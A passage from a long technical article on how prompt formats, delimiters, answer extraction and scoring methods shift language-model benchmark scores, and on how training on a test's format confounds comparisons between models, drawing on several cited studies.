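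The spread also depends on the benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B's spread was 25.0 points on MMLU, 5.1 on CommonsenseQA and only 1.8 on ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions. A spread from one benchmark therefore doesn't show how sensitive a model is in general.

GPT-4o's result is harder to compare with the others. OpenAI's interface did not give Su and colleagues the probabilities they needed, so they had the model write its answer and used a program to find the letter in it. Some of the lost points could come from errors in finding the letter. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ask more generally whether reported prompt sensitivity is a weakness of the models or largely a product of how evaluators score them.

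### Larger models and more examples

Su and colleagues conclude, mainly from Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, that larger models are just as sensitive to the delimiter. The larger model had a wider spread on CommonsenseQA (40.0 points versus 29.1) but a narrower one on MMLU (16.0 versus 18.3) and ARC-Challenge (2.6 versus 5.8). It was still sensitive to the delimiter, but these mixed results are weak evidence that size doesn't help at all.

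More examples did not remove the sensitivity either. Su and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B between two and ten examples on two classification tasks, including Banking77, in which the model sorts customers' banking questions by topic. They replaced the category names with codes such as "class_01", so the models had to learn the categories from the examples. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Banking77 could range from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a newline separated the examples.

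To see why the delimiter matters, Su and colleagues used a simpler task in which the prompt lists keys with their values and the model has to look up one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. They then compared a newline with a space using feature ablation, which scores each piece of the input by how much the output changes when that piece is removed. Relative to the average score of the other keys, the score of the key the model needed was 25% higher with the newline than with the space. They interpret this as the delimiter steering the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier parts of the text. The difference is statistically significant (t = 15.59), but it comes from one model, one artificial task and two delimiters, so it only partially explains the MMLU results.

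### Telling the model what the delimiter is

If the trouble is that a model can't tell where one example ends, then telling it should help. Su and colleagues added a line at the top of the prompt stating that the examples were "separated by" the character in question. Average accuracy rose for all three models they tried, on all three benchmarks. They describe this as a gain in robustness, but their full results allow a check on the spread as well:

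| Model and benchmark | Mean, unnamed | Mean, named | Spread, unnamed | Spread, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 39.8 | 42.7 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 49.7 | 63.9 | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 73.7 | 76.5 | 16.0 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 29.9 | 57.8 | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CommonsenseQA | 52.2 | 77.8 | 40.0 | 17.9 |

Naming the delimiter in the prompt made Qwen2.5-7B more accurate and more consistent. On MMLU, the two Llama models became slightly more accurate, but their scores varied about as much as before. On CommonsenseQA, the smaller Llama model's average almost doubled, but its spread grew by 17 points because the extra line helped far more with some delimiters than with others. The averages support the idea that unclear boundaries between examples lower these models' scores by many points.

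### Changes that hardly matter

Other edits to the prompt have almost no effect. Alzahrani and colleagues deleted the subject's name from MMLU's instruction, removing phrases such as "about earth science". With no few-shot examples, the scores of their 11 models changed by at most 0.6 points. Replacing "Answer:" with "Correct Answer:" changed scores by −0.4 to +1.4 points.

They also measured how well each new ranking agreed with the original, using the share of model pairs that stayed in the same order, so 1 means an identical ranking and 0 a reversed one. Agreement stayed above 0.9 for the edits to the instruction, so at most five of the 55 pairs among the eleven models changed order. It fell to 0.64 when they replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols, and to 0.56 when they shuffled the options in the three subjects they had edited by hand.

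Their experiment with trivial examples is more informative about format. They had GPT-4 write very easy multiple-choice questions and used them as the few-shot examples, which showed the layout but nothing about the subject. Compared with no examples, three sets of these questions changed scores by between −2.9 and +2.7 points, and rank agreement was 0.89 to 0.93. MMLU's own examples raised every model's score, by 0.4 to 4.1 points. So most of these models gained nothing from seeing the layout, presumably because they could already handle lettered questions.

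One change to the few-shot examples appears to do enormous damage. When Alzahrani and colleagues put the correct answer to every example at the same letter, they reported losses of 12 to 28 points for four models. But they compared scores on three difficult subjects with scores on the whole of MMLU. Against the same models' ordinary scores on those three subjects, the changes look like this:

| Model | Usual examples | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
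|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 41.0 | −4.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Yi-6b | 40.7 | −4.0 | −4.3 | −3.0 | −1.3 |
| Mistral-7b | 41.0 | −6.3 | +0.3 | +2.0 | −0.7 |
| Llama2-7b | 33.3 | −11.3 | −2.3 | −2.7 | +1.0 |

With about 300 questions, changes of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Putting every correct answer at A does seem to lower scores, at least for Llama2-7b, but the effect is far smaller than reported.

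The harmless edits keep the same answer letters, the same options beside them and clear line breaks between the parts. The subject's name adds little, because the question is clearly about the atmosphere. The damaging edits either change the tokens the model must produce, as new symbols do, or make it hard to see which text belongs together, as when an "&" replaces a line break and runs one example into the next.

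Some tasks depend more on their instructions than others. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) gave several OpenAI models four paraphrases of the instruction for a task about homophones, words that sound alike. Both the scores and the ranking of the models varied widely. MMLU's questions make sense without an instruction, but in a task like this the instruction specifies what to do with the words, so rewording it comes close to rewriting the question. The effect of an edit depends less on its size than on whether the model needed the part that changed.

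### Methods for making models less sensitive

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several remedies on eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They ran each task in ten formats and checked whether each remedy reduced the spread in scores across formats compared with ordinary two-example prompting.

The best remedy was batch calibration, which estimates how strongly a model favours each answer across a whole batch of questions and subtracts that preference from the model's scores. It reduced the spread significantly in six of the eight models and raised average accuracy in all eight. Since it works by removing a general preference for certain answers, its success suggests that format changes affect scores partly by shifting that preference, for instance from A to D. However, batch calibration assumes that the correct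 answers are fairly evenly distributed, and its performance fell more than any other method's when Seleznyov and colleagues made 90% of the answers in each task the same.

Averaging a model's probabilities over several formats reduced the spread in four models but also lowered accuracy, because one bad format could spoil the average.

Training on varied formats mostly failed to make models less sensitive to format. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the tasks in many different formats, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Accuracy rose substantially, but its spread across formats shrank in only one model, grew in another and did not change significantly in the remaining six. When the training questions came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of ordinary prompting.

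Su and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on a general set of instructions, one with the usual newlines and the other with randomly varied delimiters. They found no consistent benefit from the variation, but neither copy had much sensitivity to remove. On MMLU the spread was 1.2 points for the copy trained with newlines and 2.2 for the other. Both copies scored above 54% with every delimiter, while the larger Llama-3.1-8B never exceeded 52%. Su and colleagues give no figures for the 3B model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning removed the sensitivity or the model never had much.

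Prompt variation also affects alignment evaluations. In a small experiment in mid-2026, testers tried 26 variations of a few prompts on 14 models, using three evaluations that covered honesty, persuasion and flattery. To measure chance variation, they repeated the original prompts 20 times. In the flattery evaluation, nearly all the models changed more under the variations than under repetition, while the evidence from the other two was weaker. More capable models were not consistently more stable, and deeper rewording did not consistently have larger effects than formatting changes. Each evaluation had only two or three base prompts, so the results may not hold for other prompts.

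### Why a wide spread does not show tuning

Changing the character that separates the examples in a prompt moves MMLU scores by 16 points or more in every model Su and colleagues tested. It is very unlikely that any developer trained a model to do well with "!" as the separator or badly with "&". Changing the prompt normally produces differences of this size, so the spread on its own is not evidence that a developer tuned a model to a benchmark.

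A narrow spread across formats doesn't rule out benchmark tuning either, because training can raise the score in all formats at once. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same tasks they used for testing, and in most cases the spread was no different from before.

Better evidence would be an unusual advantage in the native format. Take two imaginary models, each tested in the native format and four others:

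| Model | Native format | Four other formats | Spread | Native minus mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 61, 60, 60, 59 | 11 | +10 |
| Second | 64 | 74, 68, 58, 52 | 22 | +1 |

The second model's scores vary twice as much across formats, but its score in the benchmark's native format doesn't stand out. The first model is more suspicious because it scores about the same in every format except the native one, where it scores higher.

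Su and colleagues' results allow only a rough version of this check, because they tested only single characters and MMLU's usual delimiter is a blank line (two newlines). Their setup may also have suited these models poorly, since Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both scored higher on Hanna and Feng's sample of MMLU than they did with their best delimiters in Su and colleagues' tests. Still, the single newline is the closest of the 30 characters to the usual delimiter, and one can compare each model's score with it to the model's mean over the other 29.

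Llama-3.1-8B gained 12.6 points from the newline delimiter, Gemma-2-9B 11.0, Llama-3.1-70B 6.6 and Qwen2.5-7B 2.8, while GPT-4o lost 2.2. The newline was the best delimiter only for Llama-3.1-8B. It ranked twelfth for Qwen2.5-7B and twenty-fifth for GPT-4o.

Gemma-2-9B, from a different company, gained nearly as much as Llama-3.1-8B's 12.6 points, so the size of Llama's gain doesn't by itself suggest tuning. The newline was also Llama-3.1-8B's best delimiter on ARC-Challenge and its second best on CommonsenseQA, so the advantage is not peculiar to MMLU. A more ordinary explanation is that newlines separate things in nearly all the text that models learn from. Su and colleagues found that newlines made up 67% of the delimiters in one public set of instruction data. A model's advantage in the native format would suggest tuning only if it exceeded that of its reference models and was larger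 on the suspected benchmark than on others with the same layout.

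## How the answer is scored and extracted

A new prompt layout can lower a score even when the model still gives the right answer. The evaluator's program has to find the answer in the model's text or read it from the model's probabilities, and either method can fail when the layout changes.

### From a written solution to a mark

The standard example is GSM8k, the arithmetic benchmark. Its reference solutions work through each problem in words and end with a marker, four hash signs, followed by the final number. Take an invented problem of the same kind: a farm fills 45 crates a day with 24 eggs each, so how many eggs does it pack in a day? If the few-shot examples show the marker, a model that copies them might write:

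```
45 crates of 24 eggs make 45 * 24 = 1080 eggs.
#### 1080
```

A strict program looks for the marker, takes the digits that follow it and compares them with the stored answer, 1080. A looser program ignores the marker and takes the last run of digits in the text. Here are five possible endings, all from a model that has worked out the right number:

| How the text ends | Strict program extracts | Looser program extracts |
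|---|---|---|
| #### 1080 | 1080 (right) | 1080 (right) |
| The farm packs 1080 eggs a day. | nothing | 1080 (right) |
| #### 1,080 | 1 (wrong) | 080 (wrong) |
| #### 1080 eggs, or 90 dozen | 1080 (right) | 90 (wrong) |
| 45 * 24 = 1080. To check, 1080 / 45 (the text hits its length limit) | nothing | 45 (wrong) |

Each program accepts only two of the five endings, and the accepted pair differs between programs. The prompt influences which ending the model writes. If the evaluator removes the few-shot examples, for instance, the marker no longer appears in the prompt, and the model may well finish with an ordinary sentence.

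To find out how much of a format drop comes from extraction, someone has to read the answers. Suppose a model solves 1,000 problems in the native format and the same 1,000 in a new one:

| | Native format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Right, extracted | 780 | 640 |
| Right, not extracted | 10 | 120 |
| Wrong, extracted | 205 | 200 |
| Wrong, not extracted | 5 | 40 |
| Accuracy according to the program | 78.0% | 64.0% |
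| Accuracy according to a human reader | 79.0% | 76.0% |

As long as the program never marks a wrong answer as right,

reported drop = fall in right answers + rise in right answers that the program misses

which here is (79 − 76) + (12 − 1) = 3 + 11 = 14 points. Only three of the 14 points reflect worse answers. Counting the failed extractions without reading them would give a different result. They rose from 15 to 160, or by 14.5 points, which seems to explain the whole drop, but 40 of the 160 answers were wrong anyway.

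### The first token and the written answer

Symbol scoring can also misjudge a chat model on multiple-choice tests, even though it does not need a written answer. The model may start its reply with a word such as "Sure!" instead of a letter. All four letters are then improbable as the first token, and their ranking may have little to do with the option the model goes on to choose.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two disagree. They told six chat models to reply with a single letter and compared the most probable letter at the first token with the choice in the written reply. Five of the models did as follows on MMLU:

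| Model | Replies where the two methods disagree | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama2-70b-chat | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7b-Instruct | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The scoring method also changes comparisons between models. Mistral-7b leads Llama2-13b by 13 points when scored on first tokens but by only 6 when scored on written answers, so more than half of its first-token lead comes from the scoring method.

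The first token is also more sensitive to the prompt than the written answer is. When the prompt for a set of opinion questions included a sample reply, "Answer: C", Llama2-70b-chat's most probable first letter was C about 85% of the time. Its written answers were more evenly distributed.

Written answers can also be hard to score. On replies to the opinion questions, simple string matching identified the model's choice correctly only 55% of the time, compared with 99% for a language model that Wang and colleagues had trained on about 1,000 labelled replies. Llama2-7b-chat refused to answer any of the questions in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed that subject completely on written answers, while the first-token method still produced a letter for each question.

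In a follow-up by many of the same researchers, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found an even larger gap for Google's Gemma-7b, which scored 30.2% on MMLU when graded by its first token and 50.8% when graded by its written answer. Gemma usually begins by repeating the word "Answer:", so the letter comes later. Reading the third token instead made its choices slightly more stable, but less so than its written answers.

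The follow-up also shuffled the options several times and used entropy to measure how much each model's choice varied. Entropy is 0 if the model always picks the same option and 1 if it splits evenly between two. Gemma's entropy was 0.87 when scored by first token and 0.56 when scored by written answer, while Mistral-7b's was 0.52 by both methods. First-token scoring had exaggerated Gemma's sensitivity to option order, but much of it was real.

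### The space before the letter

Even when the letter comes first, the evaluator has to decide which token counts as the letter, because "B" with a space in front is usually a different token from "B" alone. The evaluator can end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the tokens that include the space, or get the same completed text by ending it with "Answer: " and comparing the bare letters.

*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) tested 15 openly available models with the space before the answer letter either in the same token as the letter or in a separate one. On MMLU, with no few-shot examples, every model scored 0.1 to 2.5 points higher when the space and letter shared a token. Tokenizers normally split "Answer: B" this way, so using separate tokens probably gives the model a sequence that was rare in its training data.

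These small changes altered which model came first. With bare letters, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9%. With the space included, Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6%.

Some effects on other benchmarks were much larger. Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 63.3% to 75.0% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The paper's text lists this 11.7-point gain under HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene, but its detailed results show a gain of 1.3 points there.

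Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran further checks on MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B. The effect persisted with five few-shot examples (63.9% against 65.8%) but was no longer statistically significant when the model reasoned before answering (69.6% against 70.1%). It disappeared when the answer options were labeled with numbers instead of letters, because the model's tokenizer always separates a digit from the space before it.

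One of these checks is relevant to Gu and colleagues' advice to match the tokens by putting a space before each letter in the list of options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.3% with matching tokens and 63.9% without, so matching them did not help this model. In another check, moving the options in front of the question lowered its score by 17 points without the space and 16 points with it, so matching the tokens removed almost none of the drop.

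### Symbol, hybrid and cloze scoring compared

Changing the whole scoring method usually has a much bigger effect than moving a space. Alzahrani and colleagues scored their 11 models on MMLU by all three methods, with no few-shot examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of them, with RStd, the measure of selection bias, in brackets:

| Model | Symbol | Hybrid | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
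| Yi-34b | 73.4 (5.2) | 59.5 (2.6) | 49.3 (3.8) |
| Llama2-70b-chat | 61.1 (11.0) | 47.3 (3.4) | 46.3 (1.6) |
| Mistral-7b | 59.6 (4.1) | 42.9 (5.1) | 45.7 (1.3) |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 46.4 (16.1) | 37.7 (3.5) | 40.4 (1.8) |
| Llama2-7b | 41.8 (8.5) | 37.8 (3.8) | 40.8 (1.2) |

Averaged over all 11 models, hybrid and cloze scoring each lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. Showing the options did not help on average when the model was scored on their text.

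The models' scores also spanned only 9 points under cloze scoring, compared with 32 under symbol scoring, so small differences could move a model several places. Yi-6b, for example, fell to eighth place under cloze scoring but was only 3.3 points behind fourth place.

Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring as a compromise because they say it reduces selection bias on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Their MMLU results support this, with hybrid scoring giving a lower RStd than symbol scoring for nine of the 11 models. On ARC-Challenge it did so for only four, all from the Llama2 family, so the case for hybrid scoring is weaker than they suggest.

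The ARC-Challenge results also show how much a format drop depends on which format counts as native. Alzahrani and colleagues treat cloze scoring as the original method for that benchmark, and switching to symbol scoring raised Yi-34b's score from 61.5% to 90.7%. On MMLU, where symbol scoring is native, switching to cloze scoring lowered its score by 24 points. Yi-34b does far better with lettered options even on ARC-Challenge, whose native format has none, so its drop on MMLU is not specific to MMLU. The MMLU result alone could suggest that 01.AI had fitted the model to that benchmark's format.

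### Different tasks suit different methods

Symbol scoring does not always give the higher score. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared it with cloze scoring on eight benchmarks, using 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Average accuracy without few-shot examples on five of the benchmarks was:

| Benchmark | Symbol | Cloze | Symbol minus cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
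| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 77.8% | 41.5% | +36.3 |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank with one of two options) | 58.1% | 65.6% | −7.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 34.4% | 70.8% | −36.4 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that cloze scoring suits tasks like HellaSwag because language models learn to continue text during training. But many science and MMLU questions take the form "Which of the following...?" and make little sense without the options. Few-shot prompts with up to ten examples narrowed the gaps but often did not close them.

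They then trained a small classifier to choose the better method for each question. When the labels came from people applying grammatical rules, the results were usually worse than using whichever one method was better for the whole benchmark. On OpenBookQA, another science test, the average drop was 17 points. When the labels were based on which method had worked for the model, average accuracy rose by about 6 to 7 points on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA.

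These gains are probably too large to be real. Lee and colleagues say that the classifier's input includes the index of the answer. If they mean the correct answer, the classifier can learn to pick whichever method favours it. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, the very small model Qwen3 0.6B went from 52.9% to 81.2%, which is hard to explain without a leak of this kind.

The averages in the table do not depend on the classifier, and they provide a baseline for interpreting a format drop. If a model loses 36 points on HellaSwag when an evaluator switches from cloze to symbol scoring, that is no more than the average loss for these 22 models, so the drop alone does not suggest tuning.

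### Does rigid scoring explain prompt sensitivity?

Hua and colleagues argue that the scoring method explains much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They wrote 12 prompt templates for each type of task and ran seven models on six benchmarks. They compared conventional scoring with a lenient grader, a second language model that receives the question, the correct answer and the model's reply and checks whether the reply matches the correct answer.

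On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when answers were scored by comparing the probabilities of the options. With the lenient grader, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper reports a range of 17 points under the lenient grader, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation across 12 templates. The correct figure is presumably 1.7.

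Conventional scoring could go wrong on some of the templates. One tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows the instruction produces "I" as its first token, and a program that checks the first token for the answer letter will miss the answer.

Rankings also became more consistent. For the four models that both methods could score, the average rank correlation between templates (1 means identical rankings) rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenBookQA, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These correlations are rough because they are based on only four models.

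A conventional program can also be good enough. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the program recognizes equivalent expressions, and the correlation was 0.96 with either method. But the program relies on the model marking its final answer explicitly.

The improvement does not seem to depend on using recent models. With the lenient grader, Llama-2-7b-chat's standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its mean accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.9%.

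This is good evidence that rigid scoring can create large swings. In the multiple-choice comparison, however, conventional scoring used probabilities while lenient grading used written replies, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the grader and how much from letting the model write. The multiple-choice templates also kept the options in their original order, so the results do not show that order effects come from scoring.

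The total score can also stay steady while individual answers change, as happens when the options are reordered. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 86% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA Diamond. The other 48% of the GPQA questions were marked right under some templates and wrong under others, even though people did the marking.

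### Re-scoring with a lenient grader

Before attributing a format drop to the model, an evaluator should re-score the saved replies from both formats with a lenient grader. If a drop of 14 points shrinks to 3, as in the egg-packing example, most of the drop came from extraction. When the original scores came from first-token probabilities, there are no replies to re-score, so the evaluator has to rerun the test and let the model write its answers.

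Lenient graders also make mistakes, so someone should check a sample by hand. Hua and colleagues measured agreement between their grader and the students on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was at least 0.98 on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, 0.86 on MATH and 0.67 on NarrativeQA, which asks for short answers about stories.

Comparing strict and lenient scores can also reveal shallow format tuning. GSM8k comes with training problems whose solutions contain the marker, so a developer can teach a model to write it without using any test items. Suppose two models each solve 79% of the test problems. Under a strict grader, the one that has learned to end every solution with the marker and a plain number scores 79%, while the other, which often omits the marker, scores 66%. The 13-point lead disappears under a lenient grader, but it would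 remain on a replica set scored by the same strict grader.

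## How a model learns a test's format without seeing its questions

A model can learn to write GSM8K's answer marker or answer lettered multiple-choice questions without seeing any test problems. Developers can give it this practice in several ways, most of them ordinary parts of building a language model. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls all of them *training on the test task* and collects examples from developers' technical reports.

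The most direct way to expose a model to a test's format is to add instruction data (requests paired with good answers) to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo did this. Stability AI rewrote some of the pretraining data for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. A developer can also train on ready-made multiple-choice questions. MMLU comes with an auxiliary set of about 100,000, taken from the training sets of other benchmarks.

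Choosing data by benchmark score is harder to spot. Google and Meta chose the pretraining data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 by comparing how different mixes performed on benchmarks. If web pages with quizzes happened to raise MMLU scores, the developer would include more of them, and the model would get more practice with lettered answer choices without anyone intending it.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a finding by Bi and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Adding multiple-choice questions to a model's training data raised its scores on MMLU and similar tests by more than 10 points, but did not change its score on TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions without giving options. If the added questions had mainly taught the model facts, we would expect at least some gain on TriviaQA. But the two tests differ in content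 as well as format, so a cleaner test would put the same questions in both formats.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran that test as part of a larger study of 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but no separate training to follow instructions. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Most developers keep their training data private, so the researchers couldn't count how many lettered questions each model had seen and used the date of training as a stand-in. They compared models trained before and after November 2023 because developers began to mention instruction data and similar practices in technical reports in late 2023.

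Newer models also tend to have had more computing power behind them, and a fair comparison has to allow for that. The usual estimate of pretraining compute is

C ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B is much smaller but trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³, so the two count as roughly equal. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fitted this equation to the scores:

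A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy and r is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. The constant c marks the amount of compute below which models do no better than guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises beyond that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random variation. The quantity of interest is θ, the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

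The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Both leads were statistically significant, even with each family of models treated as a single group.

Every model was then given the same practice. For MMLU, the models trained on the auxiliary set of 100,000 questions three times over, and for GSM8K, they trained on about 600,000 other mathematics problems with solutions. Afterwards, the newer models scored 0.5 points lower than the older ones on MMLU, and the difference was not significant on either benchmark. Some older models that had scored no better than guessing gained more than 10 points, while most newer models gained little, as one would expect if they had already had similar practice.

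In a further experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only older models. They trained copies of these models for one pass over the same practice data and compared the copies with the originals. The copies' lead over the originals was slightly larger than the newer models' lead over the older ones, and it disappeared when both groups had further practice. Since the groups had differed only in the practice data, the experiment shows that such data can produce a lead about as large as the newer models', and that equal practice can remove a lead that comes from such data. It does not show that the newer models got their lead in the same way.

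The practice also suggested that a model can score at chance on MMLU despite knowing some of the material. Before it, every model in the Pythia family, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, scored at chance. After 64,000 practice questions, the training compute needed to beat guessing fell from about 10²² operations to 6 × 10²⁰, roughly from the scale of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model to that of its 410-million-parameter one. About 19 million tokens of reading-comprehension and quiz questions are unlikely to have taught the small models much law or chemistry. More likely, they already had some of the knowledge but lacked symbol binding, the ability to connect a letter with the option beside it.

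### The same questions with and without letters

Equal practice could remove a lead for many reasons, so experiments that change only the format, without changing the models, are more telling. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use cloze scoring, in which the model doesn't see the answer options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored all 56 models on both tests this way, then again with the options listed and lettered as in MMLU. They also removed the options from MMLU and scored it as a cloze test.

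| Test | Format | Lead of newer models at equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | lettered options (native) | 7.3 points |
| MMLU | cloze | small, not significant |
| ARC-Challenge | cloze (native) | small, not significant |
| ARC-Challenge | lettered options | about as large as on MMLU |
| HellaSwag | cloze (native) | small, not significant |
| HellaSwag | lettered options | about as large as on MMLU |

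The lead depends almost entirely on the lettered answer format rather than the questions. Training on MMLU's auxiliary set also removed the leads on the lettered versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, even though HellaSwag's task of continuing a short scene has little in common with an exam question.

Several explanations of the lead on MMLU make different predictions about the other formats:

| Why newer models might lead on MMLU | MMLU, cloze | HellaSwag, cloze | HellaSwag, lettered |
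|---|---|---|---|
| They have more knowledge and ability in general | lead | lead | lead |
| They memorized the text of the answers to both tests | lead | lead | lead |
| They memorized the correct letters in MMLU | no lead | no lead | no lead |
| They had more practice with lettered questions | no lead | no lead | lead |
| What the study found | no clear lead | no clear lead | lead |

A model that has memorized "nitrogen" as the answer to the atmosphere question should assign that word a higher probability whether or not the prompt lists the options, so memorized text should also help under cloze scoring. For MMLU alone, memorized letters are a better explanation, because a memorized "B" is useless once the letters are removed. But memorized letters would not help on HellaSwag, which evaluators normally run without letters. Memorization could explain the whole pattern only if newer models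 had memorized lettered versions of three different tests and gained about equally from each.

The same pattern appears on newer benchmarks. Hugging Face chose GPQA and MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, for the second version of its leaderboard partly because it considered contamination unlikely. GPQA's creators restrict access to its questions, and MuSR was new. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found that newer models led on both. As a share of the gap between the best and worst models, the lead was 14.5% on GPQA and 12.1% on MuSR, close to the 15.3% on MMLU. After the models had multiple-choice practice, the lead was at most 0.2 points on either test.

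These results are averages over groups of models, so they don't show that any individual newer model is free of contamination. One model could have memorized half of MMLU without changing the averages much.

They also do not show tuning to MMLU in particular. Fitting a model to the exact wording or spacing of MMLU's prompt would not explain better scores on lettered HellaSwag. The newer models seem to have become better at lettered questions in general, so a replica of MMLU with the same layout would give them the same advantage.

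### How far the inference holds

Training date is an imperfect proxy for training practice. Models from 2024 also differ from those of early 2023 in how developers filtered their data and how long they trained small models, and the comparison includes only about 20 newer models from about ten developers. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 did not change the results. As a check on their main result, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also divided the models by training language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese text led mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and equal practice removed this lead too. This suggests that the main result does not depend on dividing models by date, but the two divisions overlap considerably, and the bilingual models may differ from the others in more than practice.

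Their appendix sets out the assumptions needed for a causal claim. Because the amount of task training in a model can't be observed, they assume that more of it eventually makes no difference, and that three passes over the data bring every model to that point. Under these assumptions, task training accounts for 7.1 points of the lead on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, leaving estimated leads of −0.4 and 0.0 points. The GSM8K estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a remaining lead of about six points would still be compatible with the data.

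The fine-tuning may have taught the models more than a format. This matters most for GSM8K, because a model that works through 600,000 mathematics problems probably gets better at mathematics. The quiz questions in MMLU's auxiliary set are less likely to teach the content of its 57 subjects. GSM8K also had no equivalent of the reformulation experiments, so the disappearance of the lead there is evidence about task training in the broad sense but only weak evidence about format.

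Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy, as it initially did for several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and the Qwen 2 series. For these models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes a model, to a tenth of the usual value for their size. Training that suited the older models better does not explain why they caught up. When the researchers gave each newer model whichever of five learning rates produced its best MMLU score and left the older models as they were, the newer models' lead moved from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

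Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, give another reason not to treat fine-tuning as neutral. They compared base models with versions that the developers had trained further to follow instructions, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts was right. On GSM8K without examples, the instruction-tuned Llama3-70B scored about 58%, against 91% for the base model. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 91.5% and 95.4%. The extra training seems to have made the model more dependent on examples. However, some of the gap may come from the sampling, because Munjal and colleagues forced only the base models to begin each attempt with a different word, which produces more varied solutions.

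Cloze scoring also narrows the spread of MMLU scores, from 32 points to 9 among Alzahrani and colleagues' models. A 7.3-point lead reduced in the same proportion would be about 2 points, which could be hard to detect among 56 models. The disappearance of the lead on MMLU is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. HellaSwag is less open to this objection. Lee and colleagues' 22 models averaged 71% on it under cloze scoring, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so newer models had plenty of room to pull ahead if they were better at the task.

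Some leads also remained after the practice. On MMLU-Pro, the lead fell only from about 3.0 points to 2.4, and on the hardest problems in MATH, it shrank by a third. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice data did not match these tests well enough. The multiple-choice questions mostly had four options, while MMLU-Pro has up to ten, so the models got little practice with the letters E to J. When the researchers randomly removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the remaining lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. That supports their explanation, but a change of 0.8 points is small, and newer models may be somewhat better at difficult questions.

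Even if the inference is right, the newer models' scores are not necessarily wrong, since answering lettered questions is a real skill. The seven points are accurate as evidence that newer models do better on multiple-choice exams, but misleading as evidence that they know more law or chemistry for the same compute.

### Equal practice instead of a ban

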